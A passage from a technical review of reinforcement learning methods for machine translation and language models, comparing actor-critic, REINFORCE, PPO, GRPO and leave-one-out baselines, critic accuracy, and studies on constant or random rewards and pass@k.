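The researchers also tried using the critic more cautiously, with its predictions serving only as a baseline for REINFORCE. The table gives BLEU scores with greedy decoding. In the English-to-French row, both reinforcement learning methods also include a small supervised gradient.

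| Data and encoder | Supervised | REINFORCE, linear baseline | REINFORCE, critic as baseline | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English TED, convolutional | 19.33 | 20.92 | 22.24 | 21.66 |
| German–English TED, recurrent | 25.82 | – | 27.42 | 27.27 |
| English–French, 12 million pairs | 29.33 | – | 29.83 | 30.85 |

On the TED data, REINFORCE with the critic as a baseline did at least as well as the full actor-critic method. The full method did clearly better only on the much larger English-to-French data. Bahdanau and colleagues think that the noisier REINFORCE gradient prevented overfitting on the small data set, which obscured the actor-critic method's faster learning. Results on a task with practically unlimited data, restoring text with randomly replaced characters, give some support to this explanation. The full method made fewer errors than REINFORCE with a critic in three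 of the four settings of that task and about as many in the fourth.

The gains over supervised training shrink with beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and returns the most probable complete one. On English-to-French, the actor-critic model's lead fell from 1.5 points to 0.4. The smaller figure is more relevant because translation systems normally use beam search.

### Why the method failed with ratings alone

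Nguyen and colleagues first tried to adapt this algorithm to bandit feedback but could not get reasonable results. They point out that the algorithm needs a reference translation as input to the critic and rewards before the translation is complete, and that ratings can provide neither.

The lack of a reference seems the more serious problem. Giving the whole score at the end lowered the 2016 system's result by only about half a BLEU point, but its critic had access to the reference and could use it to estimate the score. Without a reference, the critic has to learn what a good translation of each sentence would look like and predict the effect of 50,000 possible next words, with only one score per sentence to train on. The critic also still overestimates the value of rare words, and the penalty and delayed copies that control this add settings to tune.

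Their replacement adapts advantage actor-critic, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, to translation. The critic now predicts $V$ instead of $Q$, one number per position instead of one per vocabulary word. It reads the source sentence and the sampled words. For each source sentence, the algorithm samples one translation, obtains its score $r(y)$, and updates the translation model with

$$\sum_t \big(r(y) - V_\omega(y_{<t})\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

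where $\omega$ is the critic's parameters. It then updates the critic to reduce $\sum_t \big(V_\omega(y_{<t}) - r(y)\big)^2$, so the target at every position is the final score.

A $V$ critic needs only 500 weights in its linear output layer, whereas a $Q$ critic would need 25 million, given the 500-dimensional hidden vectors and 50,000-word vocabulary of these experiments. Rare words also harm the $V$ critic less, because $V$ averages over next words in proportion to their probability.

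A poor Q critic in the 2016 algorithm makes the average gradient wrong, whereas a poor V critic used as a baseline only makes learning slower and noisier. This is because $V(y_{<t})$ does not depend on the word the model is about to sample, so, like a constant baseline, it leaves the average gradient unchanged at each position.

### Which word gets the blame?

In a toy example, a four-word translation receives a final reward of 0.4, and the critic predicts values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35 before the first, second, third and fourth words. Nguyen and colleagues subtract each prediction from the final reward, which here gives −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.05. Training therefore pushes down the probabilities of the first two words with equal weight, although the critic's prediction did not change after the first word and fell by 0.2 after the second.

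The alternative is to compare consecutive predictions. Adding a word to a text has only one possible result, so the Q value of a word is simply the value of the text with that word added. The advantage is then the value after the word minus the value before it, with the actual reward taking the place of the missing prediction after the last word:

$$\delta_t = V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t}), \qquad \delta_T = r(y) - V(y_{<T})$$

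In the example, these differences are 0, −0.2, +0.05 and +0.05, so only the second word is penalized. This is correct only if the critic's estimates are accurate. If the translation was still good after the second word and the critic underestimated it, the model will learn to avoid a harmless word.

Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, mixes the two methods. It adds up the differences from the current word onwards, shrinking each later one by a further factor of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

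$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \cdots + \lambda^{T-t} \delta_T$$

The general formula also includes a discount factor, which is usually 1 for language models. With $\lambda = 0$, only the word's own difference counts, while with $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
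|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| $\lambda = 0$, one-step difference | 0 | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | −0.08 | −0.16 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| $\lambda = 1$, reward minus value | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.05 |

A low $\lambda$ assigns credit to individual words more precisely and reduces the noise from later words, but it relies more on the critic's predictions, so the best setting depends on how accurate the critic is.

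### Results with clean scores

Nguyen and colleagues tested their algorithm on TED talks, simulating ratings with sentence-level BLEU. They also distorted the scores to imitate human raters, but the results here use the undistorted scores. The model was trained on about 165,000 source sentences once each, with a single score per sentence. For comparison, they gave the same starting model one supervised pass over the references for those sentences.

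The experiments use two measures. Per-sentence BLEU is the average score of the translations the model samples during bandit training. Held-out BLEU is the score of greedy translations on a separate test set. The fully trained starting models had gone through the supervised data about ten times, and the weak ones only once.

| Starting model | Measure | German–English: ratings | German–English: supervised | Chinese–English: ratings | Chinese–English: supervised |
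|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Per-sentence BLEU | +2.82 | +0.07 | +1.08 | +0.36 |
| Fully trained | Held-out BLEU | +1.82 | +1.48 | +0.86 | +1.18 |
| Weak | Per-sentence BLEU | +7.07 | +2.94 | +3.60 | +1.11 |
| Weak | Held-out BLEU | +1.61 | +3.94 | +0.92 | +2.31 |

Measured by per-sentence BLEU, training on ratings looks far better than training on references. But according to a footnote in the paper, over 95% of the sentences in the bandit set had already appeared in supervised training. The fully trained models had therefore been trained on nearly all of these references many times, so another supervised pass could improve them little. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models had reached full capacity, but the overlap is a simpler explanation. They acknowledge that gains on this set mainly show how well a model improves on its earlier predictions.

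The held-out scores are the better test of translation quality. Training on ratings gave higher held-out scores than training on references for German, but lower scores for Chinese, and clearly lower scores in both languages when the starting model was weak. Still, training on one score per sentence improved every model. The experiments don't show how much of this improvement came from the critic, because Nguyen and colleagues did not run REINFORCE with a simple average-reward baseline on the same data.

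### Proximal policy optimisation

The actor-critic method that most people associate with human feedback is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. It became the usual way to train language models against a reward model. PPO samples a batch of responses, computes advantages from a V critic with GAE, and then takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities,

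$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

and maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow range around 1. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further benefit when its advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 0.08 when its advantage is negative. This prevents a few lucky or unlucky samples from changing the model drastically.

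In a typical setup, a reward model scores the complete response. Each token also receives a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the distribution it had before reinforcement learning. The critic usually starts as a copy of the supervised model or the reward model, with a final layer that outputs a single number. *Back to Basics* points out that this setup can require four large models in memory at once: the model in training, its frozen reference copy, the critic and the reward model.

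### Comparing responses instead of predicting values

If a learner can score several responses to the same prompt, their average reward is already an estimate of the prompt's value. The leave-one-out baseline, which *Back to Basics* recommends, compares each of $k$ responses with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Leaving a response's own reward out of the baseline keeps the baseline independent of that reward, so the gradient stays unbiased. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. If four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best one has a baseline of 0.4, the mean of the other three, and an advantage of 0.4.

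Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It usually keeps PPO's clipped ratio. Including a response's own reward in the mean only shrinks the advantages by a constant factor, from 0.4 to 0.3 for the best response in the example. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.22, has a larger effect, raising that response's advantage to 1.34. The advantage would also be 1.34 if the four rewards were 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, so small differences that may be noise in the scores have as much effect as large ones.

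A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this sort of reason. Another variant, REINFORCE++, normalises over the whole batch because its developers consider per-prompt normalisation biased, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

#### The experimental case against PPO

*Back to Basics* compared these methods on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on dialogue from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH). It used models with about 7 billion parameters and the same reward model for every method. GPT-4 judged how often each method's outputs were better than the reference outputs in the data set. The paper's "vanilla policy gradient" is essentially the 2017 advantage actor-critic algorithm, because it subtracts a learned value from the full reward at each token.

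| Method | Baseline | TL;DR | HH, Pythia model | HH, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, no bootstrapping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, 2 responses | Other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out, 4 responses | Other responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

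Comparing the second and third rows is close to the comparison missing from the 2017 experiments. A learned value for every position did no better than a single running average. In a separate test, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 to 0, so relying more on the critic made training worse. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

*Back to Basics* attributes these results to the warm start. A well-trained language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradient varies less than the size of the vocabulary would suggest. Accepting bias to reduce variance therefore helps little.

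On the Llama model, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out with four responses. Such short responses suggest that this PPO run went wrong, so its 32-point deficit probably exaggerates how much worse training with a critic is in general. The evaluation also used no human judges.

### How good are the critics?

A group average estimates the value of the prompt alone, so it can't be used to tell where a long response went right or wrong. A critic should have an advantage there, but methods without one often match PPO. In a typical comparison, from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO after 250 training steps on an arithmetic puzzle.

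In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in the critics' predictions. They trained models on school and competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They checked a critic's prediction at a given point in a solution by sampling many continuations from that point and counting how many reached the correct answer. The predictions were often far off, and the critics ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance.

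They then used the same sampling procedure in place of the critic. For each reasoning step, VinePPO samples $K$ continuations and takes their average reward as the value:

$$\hat{V}(y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(y^{(k)}\big)$$

A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, but noisy when $K$ is small. With PPO's other settings unchanged, VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out on both mathematics data sets. The extra sampling made each round longer, but VinePPO reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

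Assigning credit to steps therefore helps in long solutions if the values are accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, which may be why methods that treat all tokens alike do so well. Their method is feasible because a computer can check thousands of extra answers, but human raters could not score several continuations of every step.

#### Flat predictions

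In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared PPO critics' predictions with success rates from 128 to 256 sampled continuations at each point in a response. The critics learned to tell successful responses from unsuccessful ones, but their predictions stayed nearly level within a response, even though the true chance of success often rose or fell sharply. Such a critic gives roughly one number per response, much as a group average does, which could explain why PPO and GRPO so often perform similarly.

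Part of the cause is the training target. When the only reward comes at the end and the critic learns from the final reward $r$ at every position, its total squared error over a response of $T$ tokens, with predictions $v_t$ and mean prediction $\bar{v}$, splits into two parts:

$$\sum_t (r - v_t)^2 = T\,(r - \bar{v})^2 + \sum_t (\bar{v} - v_t)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation within the response. In the four-word example, it makes up 98% of the critic's loss, and the variation it penalises is what identified the second word as the mistake. The critic in the 2017 translation experiments had the same kind of target, and so the same penalty. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the penalty would not matter, because the predictions with the lowest expected error are still the true values. In practice, the critic is trained on each partial response only once or a few times.

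Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical updates to the critic, since their contexts differ by one token. Their method, SP³O, therefore trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth near the end of long responses. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks.

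| Model | Benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | General reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | General reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gains are large for the smaller model and about 2 points for the larger one. Training the critic at three random positions also removes most of the penalty on variation, but the smaller model trained this way scored 36.6 on mathematics, slightly below ordinary PPO. The choice of positions apparently matters a great deal, which neither proposed cause fully explains.

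### Repairing the critic

Several other recent papers argue that developers gave up on critics too early. Critics may have performed poorly partly because they often start from a reward model, which, as *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes, does not predict the reward that the current model can expect. The VAPO method trains the critic before the policy starts to change, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites it as evidence that well-trained critics can guide long solutions.

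Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for faults by fine-tuning a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on such a set, but standard PPO collapsed even with $\lambda = 1$. Changing the clipping rule prevented the collapse without any change to the critic, so some failures that people attribute to critics may have other causes. PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, so a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96. The new rule limits the absolute change instead.

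Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again, and this time the critic was responsible. Qi and colleagues made two changes to it:

- They restricted its predictions to the range of possible rewards. An ordinary output layer can predict a value of 3 when the reward is always 0 or 1.
- They trained it on the final reward instead of on targets that contain its own earlier predictions. This is the opposite of what worked for the Q critic in 2016, which did much worse without bootstrapped targets.

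They also stopped rescaling advantages to a fixed spread in each batch. When a model solves nearly every problem, its advantages should shrink towards zero, but rescaling amplifies the remaining noise.

A fixed $\lambda$ causes another problem in long responses. At 0.99, the final difference $\delta_T$, the only one that contains the actual reward, has a weight of 0.37 for a token 100 places before the end and 0.00004 for one 1,000 places before. Updates for early tokens then depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Like VAPO, Qi and colleagues bring $\lambda$ closer to 1 for longer responses, so that the weight of $\delta_T$ at the first token stays about the same. With the repaired critic, training was faster than with $\lambda = 1$ and avoided most of the overfitting that came with a fixed 0.99. The finding in *Back to Basics* that $\lambda = 1$ is best may therefore hold only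 for critics as poor as the ones tested there.

On about 40,000 mathematics problems, the complete critic-based recipe outperformed Dr. GRPO while sampling one response per prompt instead of 16. Both methods generated the same total number of responses, so the critic-based recipe trained on 16 times as many different problems in each round. This wider coverage is a real benefit of not needing a group of responses for each prompt, but the comparison doesn't separate it from the benefit of crediting individual tokens.

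Qi and colleagues also revived the 2016 idea of giving the critic the reference, in this case the correct answer to each problem. This improved the critic's predictions and sped up learning. On the small data set, accuracy on new problems also peaked sooner and then declined, a sign of overfitting.

Even with such repairs, critics are sensitive to training settings. *T1* (2026) describes PPO training for agents that carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, using a critic as large as the agent's model. It measures the critic's accuracy by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant guess, and negative for anything worse. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11. In *EasyPPO* (2026), whose training tasks include coding problems, better critic predictions accompanied sustained gains in reward.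 This fits the view that the critic's accuracy is what matters, though an improving policy could also be easier to predict.

### When is a critic worth training?

Whether a learned critic is worth using depends mainly on how hard it is to score responses. Leave-one-out and GRPO need several scored responses to the same prompt, and a reward model or an answer checker can score these easily. For short responses with one score at the end, the evidence favours these simpler methods, which also avoid the memory and tuning that a critic requires.

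When a person rates only one translation of a sentence, there are no ratings of other translations to compare it with, so the choice is between a running average and a critic. There is little evidence on which is better. On the German-to-English TED data, the 2016 critic did better than a simple linear baseline, but it had access to the references. In the 2024 experiments, a learned value function gave no benefit, though those experiments used a reward model's scores and started from strong language models. A critic can help more when inputs differ widely in difficulty, as they did in the 2017 competition, where subtracting the running average lowered the total score.

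In long solutions and multi-step agent tasks, a few decisions can determine the outcome, and a group average cannot identify them. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning that group baselines do not generally replace a critic for this purpose. It also observes that even plain REINFORCE works unexpectedly well on language models, so lessons from those areas may not carry over. VinePPO and the 2026 repairs show gains from better value estimates, mostly on problems where a program can check the answer. Human ratings are noisier than such checks, and a critic trained on them has to predict the raters' inconsistencies as well as the quality of the text.

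## Do the gains come from the reward?

A translation model may score higher after training on ratings without having learned anything from them. Training also sharpens the model's output distribution and exposes it to new source sentences, and experimenters usually keep the saved version that does best on held-out references. One way to separate these effects from the reward's is to repeat the training with a reward that contains no information about quality.

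### A constant reward raised BLEU as much as a real one

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with a German-to-English model. They trained it with REINFORCE on a BLEU-based reward, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every token, and the score rose to 30.72.

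They suspect that much of the gain came from peakedness, the concentration of probability on a few top tokens. Entropy falls as a distribution becomes more peaked, and the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training on the BLEU reward. The model also failed to learn when they subtracted a baseline that brought the average reward to zero. Baselines normally speed up REINFORCE, so they took this as another sign that the gains came from something other than the reward.

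The constant-reward result is puzzling because the expected REINFORCE update is zero when all rewards are equal, by the same identity that keeps baselines from biasing the gradient. But individual updates are not zero. Suppose the top token has probability 0.9. When the model samples it, its logit rises by 0.1, and in the one case in ten when the model samples something else, that logit falls by 0.9. These updates average to zero, but a training run visits each context only a few times. In most contexts the model samples only the likely token and becomes more confident in it.

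Choshen and colleagues tested this in a simulation by applying one REINFORCE step with a constant reward to each of 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model. Far more of the updates raised the top token's probability than lowered it, and average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. The effect persists over further steps because updates get smaller as a distribution gets more peaked, so even a random walk with no overall direction spends most of its time at peaked distributions.

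#### Rewards that are never negative

BLEU scores are never negative, so without a baseline REINFORCE never directly lowers the probability of an output it samples, however bad the output is. Chung, Thomas and colleagues call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020). In one experiment, a learner chose between two options with rewards of 1 and 0. A baseline of −1 turned these into 2 and 1, so choosing the worse option also made it more probable. Between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse option, depending on the step size. These runs used natural policy gradient, a variant that makes much larger updates for improbable choices, and Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable result for ordinary policy gradient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) takes up the suggestion that baselines may help more by reducing committal behaviour than by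 reducing variance.

Minimum risk training has a built-in baseline, so equal rewards leave the model unchanged, as they do in REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline. A constant reward can therefore produce gains only in a method without such a baseline. When Choshen and colleagues simulated minimum risk training, they saw only a small rise in peakedness.

They also object that minimum risk training does not maximise the expected reward, because it rescales probabilities within each sample. In their one-parameter example, the best value is 0.25, but minimum risk training settles at about 0.295. The proof is sound, but the expected reward in this example is only slightly lower, at 0.560 instead of 0.5625. They point out that the two values could be much further apart in other examples.

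#### Can peakedness raise BLEU?

A more peaked distribution does not by itself produce better translations. Greedy decoding takes the top word whether its probability is 0.5 or 0.9, so its output changes only if words change rank. With beam search, sharpening can also change which complete translation scores highest. Choshen and colleagues found that more reference words ranked first after training and fewer ranked second, and that the pattern was similar with the constant reward.

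The peakedness argument does not explain why reference words in particular should move up. One possible cause is the stopping rule, which used BLEU on a development set. The references in that set gave even the constant-reward run some information about quality.

A more peaked output distribution does directly improve sampled translations, because the model picks unlikely words less often. Some of the rise in per-sentence BLEU that Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2017 could therefore have occurred with any reward.

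### Good words that start too low

Choshen and colleagues also tested how often REINFORCE can promote a good word to which the model assigns a low probability. They simulated a single softmax layer with 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The best token had a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens had a reward of 1, and all others had a reward of 0.

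After 100,000 steps, the best token had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the estimated number for real training. Minimum risk training with 20 samples did little better, and did poorly when the best token started third. In the real model, the reference word was already the top choice in about two thirds of contexts. In about half of the remaining contexts, it ranked fourth or lower.

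The simulation was pessimistic in giving each distribution its own parameters. In a neural network all contexts share parameters, so rewarding a word in one context can make it more probable in another. But the simulation was optimistic in using noiseless rewards for single tokens and a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one for translation.

### The 2021 reply

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) argue that the earlier experiments gave the model little to learn because Choshen and colleagues drew their reinforcement learning sentences from the same corpus as the supervised training. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used German-to-English TED talks, with BLEU as the simulated rating. They compared a starting model trained on the same TED data (in-domain) with one trained on a different, general corpus (cross-domain),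 and averaged each result over three runs.

Their controls included the constant reward and self-training, in which the model trains on its own translations without scores. The table gives BLEU with a beam of five. The last column shows how much the probability of the ten most likely tokens rose, relative to its starting level.

| Training | In-domain BLEU | Cross-domain BLEU | Rise in top-ten probability, cross-domain |
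|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 48.5% |
| Self-training | – | 20.35 | 46.9% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 44.1% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | 43.5% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU with average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 44.9% |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 44.6% |
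| Supervised, on references | – | 29.38 | 16.7% |

In the cross-domain setting, the constant reward produced the most peaked distributions but no gain in BLEU. This is strong evidence that the gains with a BLEU reward came from the reward. The constant-reward score is identical to the starting model's in all three runs, probably because no later version scored higher on the development set. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that training with the constant reward lowered the scores, and that a learning rate ten times lower gave an average gain of only 0.09. The constant reward also lowered the average probability of the reference words by 0.12, while the BLEU reward raised it by about 0.10.

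Shifting BLEU so that poor translations received negative rewards also added almost a point, and the average-reward baseline added almost two points. Both results fit the account of committal behaviour, though the baseline also reduces variance.

#### Exploration

Kiegeland and Kreutzer controlled peakedness directly by changing the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and makes samples more varied. They conclude that BLEU gains are not tied to peakedness, but their temperature results support this less strongly than the constant-reward results do. In the cross-domain setting, a temperature of 0.8 gave more peaked distributions and 23.82 BLEU, while 1.2 gave less peaked ones and 21.58. They attribute the difference to the model sampling too many poor translations when it explores widely in an unfamiliar domain.

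They also report that a higher temperature moved more reference words out of the lowest rank, and take this as evidence that REINFORCE can promote unlikely words. This is only a partial answer, because Choshen and colleagues had already noted that words can rise from very low ranks to middle ranks without appearing in a translation.

#### Which claims survive?

In domain adaptation, the gains from REINFORCE do depend on the reward. With a baseline and slightly reduced exploration, REINFORCE gained 4.5 points, half as much as supervised training on the references, but it gained nothing when the rewards were uninformative. The Europarl experiments of 2017 were also domain adaptation, so their gains probably came largely from the reward too, although they did not include a control with uninformative rewards.

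It is still reasonable to doubt that the gains come from the reward when a model has already trained on the same data. In-domain gains were at most about half a point in both papers. A constant reward gained 0.41 points in the first paper and 0.01 in the second, and the reason for the difference is unclear because the papers' models and settings differ in many ways.

Training made distributions more peaked in both papers, and neither paper showed REINFORCE regularly making a very unlikely word the most likely one. This limitation is the part of the 2019 critique that has held up best, and research on large language models reported it again in 2025.

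### New abilities or better odds?

Much of the recent dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks mathematics answers or tests code. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

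Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 over the two problems rises from 0.035 to 0.45. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A, so pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.5.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models scored higher at small $k$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell steadily.

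Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems from one benchmark. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$, so lost diversity explains only part of the decline.

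Training on a stronger model's written solutions, known as distillation, did raise the whole pass@k curve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of what a model can solve, then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, the new solution methods came from the teacher, so the result is compatible with the view that rewards alone mostly sharpen what a model can already do. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their finding.

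### Random rewards on mathematics problems

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and tested rewards that did not favor correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where its accuracy before training was 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, compared with 24.1 points for rewarding selected wrong answers and 21.4 points for rewarding answers by coin flip.

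The effect depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse. The effect was also much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were newer than the models' training data. Rewards other than the true one changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without training. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that added 19.4 points compared with the default one.

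These results make the default prompt a poor baseline for measuring what reinforcement learning adds. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that its gains should at least exceed those from adding a few worked examples to the prompt.

#### Clipping, memory or something else

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so coin-flip rewards push each answer's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping breaks this balance. Clipping limits relative changes, so it holds rare tokens to small increases in probability. With a clipping range of 0.2, the upper limit for a token with probability 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can limit the token's decreases but never its increases. Behaviors that are already common would then become more common at the expense of rare ones.

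When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run. They treated the mechanism as unsettled in the first version of their paper, but they present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, think the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. This is good evidence of contamination, but the habits that random rewards strengthen may also be less useful for long arithmetic than for competition mathematics. *Spurious Rewards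 Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation and searches Qwen models for the layers that retrieve stored answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither explanation is complete. They bound the clipping bias and argue that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal. They find that clipping lowers entropy, but that lower entropy alone does not raise accuracy, much as peakedness alone did not raise BLEU in 2021. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's data would not explain. However, their experiments mainly use MATH-500, the benchmark whose reliability is in doubt.

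*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Either way, what a model had already learned seems to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained successive checkpoints of a model and found that the earliest barely improved, whatever the reward. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only after further training.

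### What carries over to human ratings

The finding that training mostly sharpens the model's output distribution is less worrying for translation than for mathematics. Someone who wants a translation usually sees one output, so making good translations more probable is useful even if the model could already have sampled them. But as training continues, a sharper model explores less and gives raters fewer alternatives to judge. Yue and colleagues' test would be hard to run with human raters, who would have to read hundreds of outputs per sentence and agree on what counts as a success.

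The gains from random rewards on mathematics depended on a model that already had a strong, useful habit and a benchmark it may have memorised. Both conditions can occur in other tasks. A chat model might have a habit that raters like, such as laying out its answers tidily, and any training that strengthens this habit could raise its ratings.

In translation, the automatic score can also rise without people seeing any difference. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that Yonghui Wu and colleagues obtained BLEU gains from reinforcement learning in 2016 that their human evaluation did not confirm. The 2021 experiments used BLEU as both the reward and the test, so they show that a model can learn from an informative reward, but not that readers would prefer the resulting translations.

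The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with uninformative rewards as a routine control. For human ratings, this could be done by shuffling the real ratings among the outputs, which would keep their spread but remove their connection to quality. A constant reward would be a poor choice because methods with an average-reward or group baseline do not update on it. If independent raters liked the outputs of a model trained on shuffled ratings as much as those of a model trained on the real ones, the ratings would not have been responsible for the improvement.

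## What feedback should people give, and how much noise can training bear?

Human ratings are coarser than the BLEU scores used to simulate them, vary from person to person, and can be skewed, for example when a rater finds nearly everything poor. Training tolerates some of these defects better than others, and researchers can reduce them by changing what they ask raters to do.

### Simulating an imperfect rater

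In their 2017 simulation, Nguyen and colleagues treated the sentence-level BLEU score $s$, between 0 and 1, as the judgement of an ideal expert. They distorted this score before giving it to their actor-critic learner, then measured how much the undistorted score improved. To make ratings coarse, they rounded the score to one of $g + 1$ levels:

$$s' = \frac{\mathrm{round}(g\,s)}{g}$$

With $g = 5$, a score of 0.37 becomes 0.4. With $g = 1$, it becomes 0, like every other score below 0.5.

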